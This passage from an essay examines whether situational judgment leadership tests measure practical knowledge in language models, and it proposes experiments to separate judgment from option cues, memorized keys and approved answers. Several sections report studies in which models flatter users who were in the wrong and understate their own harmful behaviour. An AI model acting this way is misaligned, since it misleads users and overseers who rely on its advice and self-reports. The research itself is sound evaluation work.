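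Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1.59 standard deviations above the applicants on that teamwork test. If losing the scenarios cost a model about as much as it cost people, a model with a very good grasp of general rules could ignore every scenario and still beat the average applicant. (The adults picked only the best option, so the comparison is rough.)

Lievens and Motowidlo (2015), in *Situational Judgment Tests*, proposed that the tests mostly measure general knowledge of what works in some area of life rather than judgment of particular situations. On this view, someone who does well without seeing the scenarios is not cheating, because it is true and useful to know that helping a colleague usually works better than ignoring her. But Krumm and colleagues cite the example of a person who knows that agreeable behaviour is generally effective, then learns on the job that the disagreeable response works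 best in some situations. Someone leading a particular team needs to know such exceptions as well as the general rule.

Later research suggests that the options matter more than the scenarios. *Taking the Situation in Situational Judgment Tests Seriously*, the final report of a project funded by the German research foundation DFG, concludes that versions with only the options best predicted answers to the complete items. Reznik (2026), in a dissertation from the same research group, found that most of the tests' validity comes from the options. In the team-role study, removing the scenarios did not significantly change how well scores predicted broad ratings of job performance, but it did weaken the prediction of some narrower qualities, such as how well colleagues thought a person adapted to others.

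Evidence also suggests that reading a situation well is a skill. Rockstuhl and colleagues (2015) showed people video scenarios about dealing with other cultures and asked them to interpret each situation as well as judge the responses. The interpretations predicted how peers later rated their performance, beyond what the judgments of responses predicted. Ordinary tests don't include an interpretation question, but a tester could add one for a model, for example by asking why Marta has probably been cancelling the sessions.

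### Models that answer without the question

Nobody appears to have published the scenario-removal experiment with a language model and a leadership test, but researchers have done the equivalent with exams of factual knowledge. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the answer choices from three sets of questions, without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the model scored higher than it would have by always picking the letter that was most often correct. Memorization alone did not explain this result.

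In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models on questions from school to graduate level. All scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 56% of the school science questions right without seeing them, compared with about 25% from guessing. Letting models reason before answering significantly raised their scores in 25 of 36 comparisons when they had the question, but in only 15 when they did not.

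The researchers also read 180 explanations that three of the models gave for their choices. The models sometimes used crude cues, but more often they recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if its answer was right, but only 9% of the time if its answer was wrong. Such explanations are not a perfect record of how a model reached its answer, although these passed several checks.

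A model could do the same with a judgment test. The options of the Marta item mention an urgent job, a recruit's complaint and sessions that must go ahead, so a capable model could probably reconstruct most of the story. People seem to rely less on reconstructing the scenario. In the leadership study, eight raters tried to tell which statements belonged to the missing scenarios, with accuracy between 53% and 91% depending on the item. People who answered without the scenario did no better on the items where it was easiest to reconstruct, but eight raters are too few to settle the matter.

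One crude cue is an option that stands out from the others, so the wording of the options matters. A science question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only thing that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. In a leadership test, the option that stands out might be the only one that mentions listening or the only one without a threat.

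A model that can answer from the choices alone may still use the question when it has it. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) tested this with questions on which a model that relied only on the choices would lose points. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, so none of them seemed to owe its rank to this shortcut. Removing the scenario therefore shows how much of a test a model could solve without judging the situation, but not how it answers when the scenario is included.

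Testing models without the question is still useful for finding weak items. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags possible shortcuts by taking a majority vote of three strong models that answer this way, because one model's results are noisier. Models also score much higher on items they can solve without the question. A tester could give three models a leadership test without its scenarios, then report the evaluated model's score separately for the items those three failed to solve.

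### Tests the model has seen before

Contamination can mean that a model was trained on an item without its scoring key, on the item with its key, or on a coaching book of similar items and recommended answers. Only training on the item with its key lets the model recall the answer that earns points. A model trained on a coaching book learns the habits of test writers, which may carry over to items it has never seen.

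The problem is well documented for psychological questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall the items and how they are scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. Judgment tests are less famous, so models may recall less of them, but the Army's leadership inventories and the British medical practice paper are public.

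A model with web access may be able to look up the answers without having memorized them. *JFinBench* (2026), which tests models on the latest Japanese certification exams in finance and related fields, gives an attempt zero if the model was exposed to the answer key while using its tools. Anyone who gives a model a leadership test should turn off web search or read the record of what the model looked up.

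People who test humans worried about leaked questions long before language models took such tests. *The validity of a behavioural multiple-mini-interview within an assessment centre* describes a judgment test for doctors who wanted to train as general practitioners. Candidates took the test at different times over two weeks, so the organizers used five parallel versions to prevent early candidates from helping later ones.

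**Unpublished keys** are the easiest safeguard. They stop a model from memorizing the official answers, but not from seeing the items or other people's opinions about them. For example, the teamwork test's key is available only on request, but Freudenstein's (2020) dissertation, *Underlying Psychological Processes of Situational Judgment Tests*, lists an English translation of the test among its appendices. An unpublished key also doesn't stop a model from averaging or answering from the options alone.

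Newly written items protect better, as long as the tester keeps them offline until after the test. They take a lot of work, because experts have to build a new key and a group of people has to take the new test before anyone can interpret a score. Language models can help write the items. In *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write items about personality, not leadership, and validated them on people. But a model should not write the test it will take, because the options could reflect what it already treats as a good answer, and it would then recognize that answer during the test.

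Rewriting existing scenarios takes less work than writing new items. Changing the names, industry and phrasing while keeping the important facts makes the text harder to recognize, and the old key and norms should still roughly apply. A strong model may recognize the item anyway. Changing a fact that decides which option is best is safer, because a model that remembers the old answer will then get the item wrong. The old key and norms no longer apply to that version, so experts have to confirm the new answer.

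### Four changes that separate the explanations

A tester can combine these ideas by giving the model the original test, then versions with four kinds of change. Each item goes in a fresh conversation so that the model can't compare versions.

1. **Remove the scenario.** Keep the question and the options, tell the model that the description is missing, and ask it to choose anyway. If possible, give the same version to people, since they also solve many items this way.

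2. **Alter the scenario so that the best option changes.** If only Marta holds the licence for the urgent job, the best option changes from A (sharing out that job) to C (training the recruit yourself). If Marta is leaving the depot in two weeks, the best option is probably D (handing the training to another technician permanently). The tester should also make changes that don't matter, such as giving the depot nine technicians instead of eight, to see whether the model changes its answer whenever it notices an extra detail.

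3. **Reword the options.** Keep each action the same but change how appealing it sounds. Option B, which reveals the recruit's complaint, could become "Have an open and supportive conversation with Marta about what the recruit told you." It still breaks the recruit's confidence.

4. **Use fresh items.** Write new scenarios and options about similar problems, and give both the old and the new items to people to compare their difficulty. Suppose a model falls from 85% on the old items to 70% on the new ones, while people fall from 60% to 58%. The new items are slightly harder, but that explains only about 2 of the 15 points.

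The altered scenarios are the most informative. A pair counts as correct only if the model chooses the best option in both the original and the altered version. A model that ignores the scenario and always picks the same option gets no pairs right, however good that option sounds. A model that guesses gets one pair in 16 right on average. About 30 pairs are enough for a useful estimate. If a model gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

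Experts should choose the best option for each altered version without knowing which answer the tester intended. It helps to plan the changes from the start. *Measure what Matters* generates police scenarios from a list of features, including the situation's urgency, its ambiguity and whether the other person is a peer, a subordinate or a superior. A tester could keep the options of a leadership item fixed and vary one feature at a time. Some details are more useful than others. *Situation descriptions in situational judgment tests* (Schäpers, Krumm and colleagues, 2026) found that people solved more items when the scenario contained cues relevant to the personality trait the item was about.

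The table gives the result that each explanation predicts.

| Change | Judging the scenario | Answering from the options | Remembering the key | Giving the average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario removed | Score falls | Score hardly changes | Score hardly changes if the options are enough to recall the item | Score falls if people's average answer gets worse |
| Scenario altered | Answer changes to the new best option | Answer stays the same | Answer stays with the old key | Answer changes where most people would change theirs |
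| Options reworded | Score hardly changes | Score falls if it depended on the wording | Score may fall if the model remembered the exact wording | Score hardly changes if people ignore the wording |
| Fresh items | Score changes about as much as people's | Score stays high if the new options contain similar clues | Score falls more than people's | Score stays high if the public agrees with the key |

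None of the four changes can reliably show whether a model is judging the scenario or giving the average opinion. Both should produce nearly the same results, because the average opinion contains many people's judgments of the scenario. To tell them apart, the tester needs items on which experienced leaders and the public disagree, and some independent reason to think the leaders are right.

Results will often be mixed. For example, two models might both get 85% on the original items and 60% with the scenarios removed, but the first might get 75% of the altered pairs right and the second only 20%. Both can solve many of the items from the options alone, but only the first usually adapts its answer when the facts change, a difference that their scores on the original test don't show.

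## Telling practical knowledge from recognition of approved answers

A model that changes its answer when the facts of a scenario change is taking those facts into account. It may have the practical knowledge of an experienced leader, or it may only be recognizing which answers people would approve of, because approval depends on the facts too. Most people approve of a manager who consults her team about next year's plans, but few would approve of one who called a meeting while the building was on fire.

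### The case for practical knowledge

Much managerial experience has been written down. Managers publish memoirs, ask strangers online how to handle a difficult employee, and complain about their own bosses. The company commander with the micromanaging superior had to work out his lesson alone, but he later told researchers about it and the Army published the story. Anyone can now read it, including companies that collect text for training models.

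The tests also cover only the tacit knowledge that researchers can write down as response options, so they leave out whatever leaders know but can't express. A model may lack that knowledge, but this isn't a reason to discount its high score, because the tests don't measure it in people either.

Psychologists credit people with tacit knowledge when their answers agree with those of experts, or with a theory. They don't check how a lieutenant colonel, for example, arrived at his ratings. By the same rule, a model whose ratings agree with the experts' should also be credited with tacit knowledge.

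Experience is not a reliable sign of tacit knowledge. Hedlund and colleagues mention two studies, one of civilian managers and one of military leaders, in which people with more years in the job or organization scored lower. People of higher rank scored higher, so the reviewers concluded that time in a job doesn't guarantee learning. They still treat experience as necessary for acquiring tacit knowledge, and by that definition a model has none, whatever it scores. But the definition only affects what we call the model's knowledge, and a manager who asks for advice wants to know whether it will work.

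### The case against

Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who named tacit knowledge, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, a person can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi held that some tacit knowledge can never be put into words, whereas Sternberg's group use the term more loosely, for knowledge that a patient interviewer can often draw out.

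Leadership probably involves plenty of the tacit knowledge Polanyi described. A good manager may notice that someone has gone quiet in a meeting and change the subject before she could explain why. Test takers given a written scenario don't have to notice such things themselves, so even a perfect score leaves out much of what makes a leader good, for people as well as models.

Polanyi's argument is less decisive against models than it first appears. A model doesn't store what it has learned as a list of statements, and it can do many things that no text explained to it. For instance, it writes idiomatic English, though nobody has written down all the rules. It could also learn patterns in how people treat each other at work from emails and dialogue whose writers never described those patterns.

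A model can't learn from text what the text doesn't record, such as most tones of voice. It also gets little of the feedback a manager gets from trying something and seeing whether it worked. It has mostly read what people said about what worked, and advice can circulate for decades because it sounds right.

Training may make this worse by rewarding agreeable answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models, including GPT-4o, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who got a flattering reply about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the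 model more and rated its replies as better, so training a model on such ratings would teach it to flatter.

Cheng and colleagues also report in their 2025 preprint that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict. When a manager complains about an employee, that other person is the employee.

How often models flatter users varies, though. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found flattery in 9% of guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Among all guidance conversations, the rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. After Anthropic trained against these patterns, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, with another Claude model as the grader, and it acknowledges that it can't tell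 how much of the improvement came from the new training.

Flattering a user is also different from giving a socially desirable answer. Most people disapproved of the author in the Reddit posts, so the models that took the author's side gave the answer that fewer people approved of. A situational judgment test has no user hoping to hear that he was right, and nothing in the Marta item indicates which option the reader would prefer. The research on flattery shows what training can reward, but it doesn't show that flattery raises test scores.

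### Why a total score can't settle it

On many items, the approved answer is also the keyed answer. Suppose this is true of 16 items on a 20-item test. A model that always gives the approved answer scores 80%. A model with practical knowledge that covers 80% of the items, and that gets the rest wrong, also scores 80%. Only the other four items distinguish the two models, because the first gets none of them right and the second gets about three.

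Real models are probably a mixture, which a tester can estimate with enough items of both kinds. Let *k* be the share of items on which the model knows what works. On the rest, let *a* be the chance that it picks the approved option, and assume that otherwise it picks evenly among the other three. Its expected scores are then

approved answer is keyed: k + (1 − k) × a

approved answer is not keyed: k + (1 − k) × (1 − a) ÷ 3

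If the model scores 90% on the first kind and 50% on the second, *k* is about 0.47 and *a* about 0.81. The model therefore uses practical knowledge to answer slightly under half of the items, far fewer than its 90% score on the first kind alone would suggest. On the rest, it usually picks the answer that sounds good.

This estimate assumes that the two kinds of item are equally difficult, which is unlikely. Experienced leaders probably also do worse on items where the approved answer is wrong. If their scores drop from 85% on the other items to 70% on these, part of the model's much larger drop is due to the items being harder.

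### Items on which the approved answer is wrong

The effective response is sometimes directive, unpopular or hard on someone. A manager may have to take a well-liked technician off brake repairs today for twice skipping a safety check, though a friendly private talk sounds kinder. A manager may also have to turn down a popular request for extra leave because the work would fall on the two people who didn't ask. Emergencies are less useful for telling practical knowledge from recognition of approved answers, because nearly everybody approves of a leader who takes charge in a fire.

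A good source of subtler items is a model of decision-making that Victor Vroom and Phillip Yetton published in 1973 and Arthur Jago later helped extend. According to Think Insights' *Vroom-Yetton-Jago Decision Model*, a leader answers up to seven yes-or-no questions, which lead to one of five procedures. These range from deciding alone to accepting what the group decides. In the three between, the leader collects facts from individuals, consults them one at a time, or consults them as a group, then makes the decision.

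Here is an invented item in two versions, which share an opening and four options.

> You run a repair depot with eight technicians. Two of its four lifts will be out of use next month, so half the technicians will have to work evenings for four weeks. Somebody has to settle who works when.
>
> *Version 1.* You have three weeks to settle it. You don't know who can manage evenings, and several technicians have said they won't stick to a rota they had no part in. They all want the depot to keep up with its orders.
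>
> *Version 2.* Head office needs the rota by noon today. Last week every technician gave you a list of the evenings they could work. No rota will please everyone, but the technicians have always stuck to the ones you set. They all want the depot to keep up with its orders.
>
> A. Set the rota yourself and tell the technicians.
>
> B. Ask individual technicians for any facts you need, then set the rota yourself.
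>
> C. Call the technicians together, hear their views, then set the rota yourself.
>
> D. Put the problem to the technicians together and accept the rota they agree on.

| Question | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the quality of the decision matter? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it depend on the technicians' commitment? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the leader have enough information? | No | Yes |
| Would they accept a decision made alone? | No | Yes |
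| Do they share the depot's goals? | Yes | Yes |
| How much time is there? | Three weeks | Until noon |
| Best option under the theory | D | A |

In version 2, a meeting would use up the morning collecting information the leader already has, even though it sounds respectful. A model that always favours the most participatory option therefore gets only version 1 right, while one that always picks C, which sounds both respectful and responsible, gets both wrong. Such pairs could confirm or rule out habits like ChatGPT-5's apparent leaning towards consultation on the Leadership Judgement Indicator.

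A third version could detect a model that has learned only one rule, that a leader should decide alone when time is short. It would keep the three weeks but add that most of the technicians would rather let orders slip than work evenings. Because the technicians would no longer share the depot's goals, under the theory the leader should again make the final decision, and D would no longer be the best option.

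A language model that gets all three versions right has not necessarily shown tacit knowledge. The Vroom-Yetton model is in many management textbooks, so the language model may be applying a published rule. Applying a rule is still more than recognizing a pleasant answer, but testing tacit knowledge also requires items based on lessons that leaders learned outside the textbooks. Without evidence from experienced leaders or from results, calling an answer "effective" would only mean that theorists approve of it.

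The test also needs items on which the tough option is wrong, because otherwise a model could score well by always choosing it. The Geneva subtest on managing other people's emotions at work is balanced in this way. The models' high score on it is probably the best evidence so far against the simplest version of the view that they only recognize approved answers, although their training data may have included the theory behind the scoring key.

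Another approach is to offer options that sound equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested this with a personality questionnaire. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 50 invented people and were told to answer either honestly or so as to make the best possible impression. When the models rated one statement at a time, the instruction to impress shifted the scores towards the ideal for every model on all five personality traits, 45 shifts in total. When they compared two equally desirable statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant, but the scores generally matched the invented personalities somewhat less well.

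The designer of a leadership test could have people rate how good each option sounds, then keep sets of options with similar ratings. This is harder than with personality statements, because how good an option sounds depends on the scenario. Raters would have to read the scenario and judge how good each option sounds while ignoring how well it would work, which they may not be able to do.

### What models do when they can tell what looks good

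The recognition reading requires that models can identify an ideal answer, and they have been able to for years. *Can a computer outfake a human?* (Phillips and Robie, 2023) compared how well four chatbots and a group of students could fake personality tests of the kind employers use. GPT-4 gave more ideal answers than 99.6% of the students on a test that is easy to fake, and than 91.8% on a harder one. A follow-up, *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), compared 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT in each of two experiments. Without coaching, the chatbot did not consistently do better than the adults.

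Models can also shift towards ideal answers without being asked to. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave now outdated models a personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes. When GPT-4 got 20 questions at a time instead of one, its answers moved towards the desirable end of all five traits, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the questionnaire as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect as giving it five questions at once.

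*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) found a similar pattern with four health questionnaires. Four OpenAI models from 2024 answered as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, they gave healthier answers when given all the questions together. But GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when given the whole alcohol questionnaire. O'Malley also notes that a longer prompt could change the answers in other ways, for example by making the model adopt a more clinical tone.

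A desirable score can be accurate rather than biased. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.27 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.11 for neuroticism, while people averaged 3.66 and 3.04. A chatbot that is nearly always polite and calm may be describing itself correctly. The shift that Salecha and colleagues found is better evidence of bias, because the same model gave different answers to the same questions.

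Researchers who study people often describe a concrete case instead of asking about attitudes directly, so that people are less likely to give the answer that makes them look good. Situational judgment tests also describe cases, so they might offer some of the same protection. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) gives this idea some support, citing work in which models avoided claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them in response to indirect prompts.

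More recent evidence is discouraging. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models and roughly 2,000 people to judge individuals, such as job applicants or possible tenants, from descriptions. This method reduces socially desirable answers in people. Models trained to follow instructions tended to judge members of marginalized groups more favourably than people did, and sometimes reversed the human bias, although biases against those groups persisted in less explicit tasks. The researchers suspect that mentioning such a group triggers behaviour the models learned in later training.

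The study is about prejudice, but its method would also work well for leadership tests. Weeber and colleagues compared most of their models with versions that had not yet had this later training, and the tendency was stronger after it. A tester could give both versions of an open model the same leadership items. If the later training raised scores only on items where the approved answer is also the keyed one, it would have taught the model to give approved answers rather than to lead. The earlier versions often fail to give a usable answer, so the tester would need many runs.

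### Approved by whom?

If models simply gave the answer most people approve of, they would rarely contradict a large majority. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested this with 2,262 short dilemmas about traits such as empathy and assertiveness. In each dilemma, a user asks for advice on choosing between two opposite actions. Ten people chose the action they thought better, and 25 models gave advice in their own words. When eight of the ten people agreed, even the larger models advised the other action in 15% to 20% of cases.

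In one leadership dilemma, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as their panicking team and asks whether to admit it. Nine out of ten people said to hide the fear. Claude Sonnet 4's answer was to admit it, on the grounds that vulnerability builds trust. In another dilemma, a colleague is spreading damaging lies about the user's work in an office where people dislike conflict. Eight out of ten people would confront the colleague at once, but Gemini 3 Flash's answer was to let it go.

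The models' advice in both cases resembles a certain style of management writing, which may be where they learned it. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate disagreements, so the examples show that a model can favor a different answer from the public, but not how common this style is. When people were evenly divided, one answer from each of ten models from different families still agreed at least 83% of the time, so the models seem to share many leanings. The objective-setting item that all five chatbots got wrong on the teamwork test could be another example of a shared leaning.

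The ten people only said what they preferred, and nobody observed a frightened team under either kind of manager, so we still don't know who was right about the layoffs. A tester who wants to separate approved answers from effective ones therefore has to measure both approval and effectiveness. The tester also has to say whose approval was measured, because an option the public dislikes may still be the one a model's trainers would have rewarded.

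### "Should" and "would" for a model

When people say they should do one thing but would do another, they usually know the better action but don't take it. The same comparison may mislead when applied to a model, because it assumes that "should" answers show what the model knows and "would" answers show what it habitually does.

The second half of that theory looks weak. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated .04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to .24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at .28. The models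 also understated their own harmful behaviour, predicting rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar mismatch between models' self-ratings and their advice. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, but when people disagreed about a dilemma, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

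Nobody seems to have given models the same leadership test with both instructions, "What should you do?" and "What would you do?" If the answers differed, the model might be predicting its own failings, but it might also be imitating the way people admit to theirs. The change of wording could also have shifted a few close choices, so the tester should compare that difference with the effect of a rewording that keeps the meaning, such as "Which response is best?" instead of "What should you do?"

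If a model gave the same answers to the "would" and "should" questions, that would prove even less. It might have practical knowledge and no bad habits, or it might treat both questions as requests for the approved answer, as candidates for medical college probably do. Models also tend to describe themselves favourably, so a model's "would" answer may move towards its "should" answer even if it would behave differently.

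Evaluators can learn more by asking the model, in separate conversations, which response would work best and which one most people would approve of. If experienced leaders answer these two questions differently on an item but the model gives the same answer to both, it has not shown that it can tell effective responses from approved ones. If it distinguishes them correctly but still recommends the approved response to a manager who asks for advice, it has the practical knowledge but isn't using it.

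## Checking scores against what models do

A model may act differently when it manages people than its test answers suggest. Testers can check this by comparing its test score with its behaviour. Researchers have made this comparison for people and found a criterion validity of around .2 to .3 for situational judgment tests in general, but the same figure may not hold for models.

The correlation comes from people who differ in their scores but are alike in many other ways. Most supervisors who take a leadership test want to keep their jobs, can remember last week, and have to keep working with their staff. A supervisor who answers that a manager should follow up on a broken promise will probably remember the promise. A model can learn the same answer from management books without having any record of what happened last week.

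Suppose that among supervisors, attentiveness to other people correlates .6 with test scores and .5 with good leadership, and that nothing else connects the two. Scores would then correlate .6 × .5 = .30 with good leadership. If a model gets its answers without relying on attentiveness, the .6 doesn't apply to it, so the .30 doesn't either. Similarly, children who are quick at mental arithmetic tend to be good at mathematics generally, but a calculator's speed isn't evidence that it can do geometry. The model's score may still correlate with good leadership for some other reason, but the studies of people can't show that.

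### Measuring the correlation across models

A defender of the tests can reply that researchers could measure the correlation again for models, by giving the test to many of them, having each one lead, and checking whether the higher scorers lead better. In principle this answers the objection, because how a model arrives at its answers would no longer matter.

The difficulty is getting enough data. A study needs about 85 test takers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .3. If a study of 16 models measures a correlation of .30, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.23 to .69. With 85 models, the range is .09 to .48. Models from one company also share much of their training, so 85 models from ten companies provide less information than 85 unrelated people would. The models' scores also have to differ, but the six chatbots that took the British exam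 for doctors, for example, scored too close together for any difference to be statistically significant.

Researchers disagree about what should count as a test taker. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) treated each model as one individual. Other researchers have had a single model play many characters and treated the characters as a sample of people. Jung and colleagues object that the results may then depend on which characters the researchers chose. A correlation across characters also shows only whether a model plays a role consistently, which is of little use to someone deciding between two models.

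Finally, the study needs a measure of how well each model leads, which is the hardest part to get. Most existing research compares test scores with something easier to collect.

### Psychological tests against behaviour

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and morality, and then examined how the same models responded to ordinary requests. The questionnaires ask whether the respondent agrees with statements, such as the claim that women seek power by controlling men, so they are not situational judgment tests.

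For each questionnaire, the researchers chose one task that might reveal the same attitude. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that fit gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to pairs of users who differed only in race, and the researchers checked whether the models suggested better-off areas to the white users. For morality, the models advised people with dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to the manager, and GPT-4o judged which moral values the advice upheld. Every model did everything five times.

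The questionnaires seemed to work in some respects. Most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as people did, and the scores correlated with one another as theory predicts, at .47 for sexism and racism. Answers were less consistent when the order of the answer options was reversed. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

Across the 16 models that could do the tasks, the correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were negative or weakly positive. For sexism and racism, they were weakly to strongly negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but wrote letters that praised female candidates for being warm and generous.

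With only sixteen models, the true correlation could be modestly positive even where the measured one is near zero, though chance is a poor explanation for a strong negative one. The behavioural measures are also debatable, because counting warm words is a rough way to detect sexism and each questionnaire was compared with only one task. Still, anyone who checked only whether the questionnaires agreed with one another would have concluded that they were valid.

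The result may apply less to leadership tests. Jung and colleagues suspect that a blunt question about women or Black people triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. The Marta item, about the technician who keeps cancelling a recruit's training, is much closer to an ordinary request for advice. But a model could also have learned in training what a good manager sounds like, which would give leadership tests a similar weakness.

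*Measure what Matters* makes the best case that situational judgment tests do better than questionnaires. Its scenarios are about police work, and each has six reasonable responses, each representing a personality trait such as agreeableness or conscientiousness. No response is right or wrong, so the test gives a profile of a model's tendencies instead of a score for good judgment.

The researchers had models, mainly the small Gemma-3-4b, answer as invented police officers of eight types, such as a problem solver and an officer who avoids work. They then compared the resulting trait scores with results on other benchmarks. Agreeableness on the judgment test correlated .70 with results on EmoBench, a test of emotional intelligence, while agreeableness on an ordinary personality questionnaire correlated .51. The judgment test and the questionnaire correlated only moderately with each other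 (.25 to .35).

Describing a concrete case therefore seems to have some value. But EmoBench is another written test, and a model that is good at choosing warm answers on one can be expected to do the same on the other. The warm traits were also associated with worse results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Average differences between the invented officers accounted for only 3.8% of the variation in responses, compared with 38.9% for the scenario. The police data include no record of any officer, real or simulated, dealing with the public.

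Later studies compare what models say they prefer with what they choose, and the results depend on how the researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that letting models answer neutrally when asked for a general preference made their stated preferences correlate much more strongly with their choices in concrete cases. When they could also answer neutrally in the concrete cases, many models consistently replied that it depends or that both options were equal, and the correlation fell to zero or became negative. Situational judgment tests don't allow neutral answers, so a model that chooses a definite option on a test might tell a real manager that it depends.

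The "choices" in that study are still answers about described cases. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) is stricter, because a model has to carry out whatever task it picks. The study covers 20 models from ten providers, and the models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Much of a manager's job is giving unwelcome answers about pay, performance or who has to work on Saturday. A model could choose "tell her plainly that the work is not good enough" on a test and still avoid that conversation if it had a choice of tasks. Nobody seems to have checked this with leadership items.

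### An experiment that measures leaders by their teams

Weidmann and colleagues compared what teams achieved under different leaders. All 249 leaders were people, and the language models were followers.

Each leader worked on a series of puzzles with three followers. In one puzzle, the team has to identify a rare fish and the virus that has infected it, with five possible answers to each question. Every member gets eight clues, four that the whole team has and four that only that member has. Some clues rule out an answer. For example, the fish lacks yellow spotted scales, so it can't be the Yellowfish. Others are true but useless, such as a note about migration. Psychologists call this kind of puzzle a hidden profile, because no single member has all the clues.

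Followers could write only to the leader, who could write to all of them, so the leader had to draw out their private clues, watch the time, and combine the information. At the end, the leader divided 100 percentage points among the five answers, and the team scored higher the closer this division was to the correct one. The table shows typical answers from leaders one standard deviation above and below average, on a question where the clues leave two answers equally likely.

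| Answer | Good leader | Poor leader | Correct division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 28 | 50 |
| B | 17 | 18 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| E | 33 | 18 | 50 |

The poor leader has learned almost nothing from the team. Good leaders solved 53% of the questions and poor ones 10%.

Each leader led six randomly assigned human teams. Averaging over six teams largely evens out the luck of having bright followers, so a leader's average shows what he or she contributed. Replacing an average leader with a good one raised a team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations. Squaring that gives 0.42, so differences between leaders accounted for roughly 40% of the variation in team scores.

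The same people also led six teams in which GPT-4o played all three followers. About half of the leaders started with human teams, and the rest started with AI teams. The researchers wrote new puzzles for the study, so GPT-4o could not have seen the solutions in training.

Leaders' averages with AI teams correlated .67 with their averages with human teams. Correcting for luck in both averages raised the correlation to .81, with a margin of error from .72 to .88.

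Part of that agreement could reflect skill at puzzles. To account for this, every leader took tests of typing speed, abstract reasoning and solving similar puzzles alone before the team sessions. After controlling for those skills, the correlation was .69 corrected and .52 uncorrected. Good leaders still improved their teams' scores by about 0.55 standard deviations, so these skills explained less than half of their advantage.

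Weidmann and colleagues also analysed the messages. Leaders who asked more questions, exchanged more turns with their teams and wrote "we" and "us" more often did better with both human and GPT-4o teams, but those who wrote more words did not. Leaders who expressed more positive feeling had clearly better results with human teams, but the link was only about half as strong with GPT-4o. The ability to read emotions in faces correlated slightly more strongly with results in human teams (.45) than in GPT-4o teams (.37), though that difference could be due to chance.

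The .81 is far higher than any validity of a judgment test, but it compares two versions of one exercise, with the same rules and similar puzzles. It shows that AI followers can stand in for human ones when the leader is a person. The researchers don't yet know whether success in the exercise predicts success as a manager, and they call testing this the crucial next step. The exercise also covers a narrow part of leadership, because the followers have no reason to resist the leader, the leader doesn't have to discipline anyone, and the team breaks up once the puzzle is over.

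### Putting a model in the leader's place

With few changes, the same design could test a model as a leader. The model would get the leader's clues and write to three human followers through the same chat, with the same time limit. The tester would randomly assign followers to a model or human leader and compare the teams' scores.

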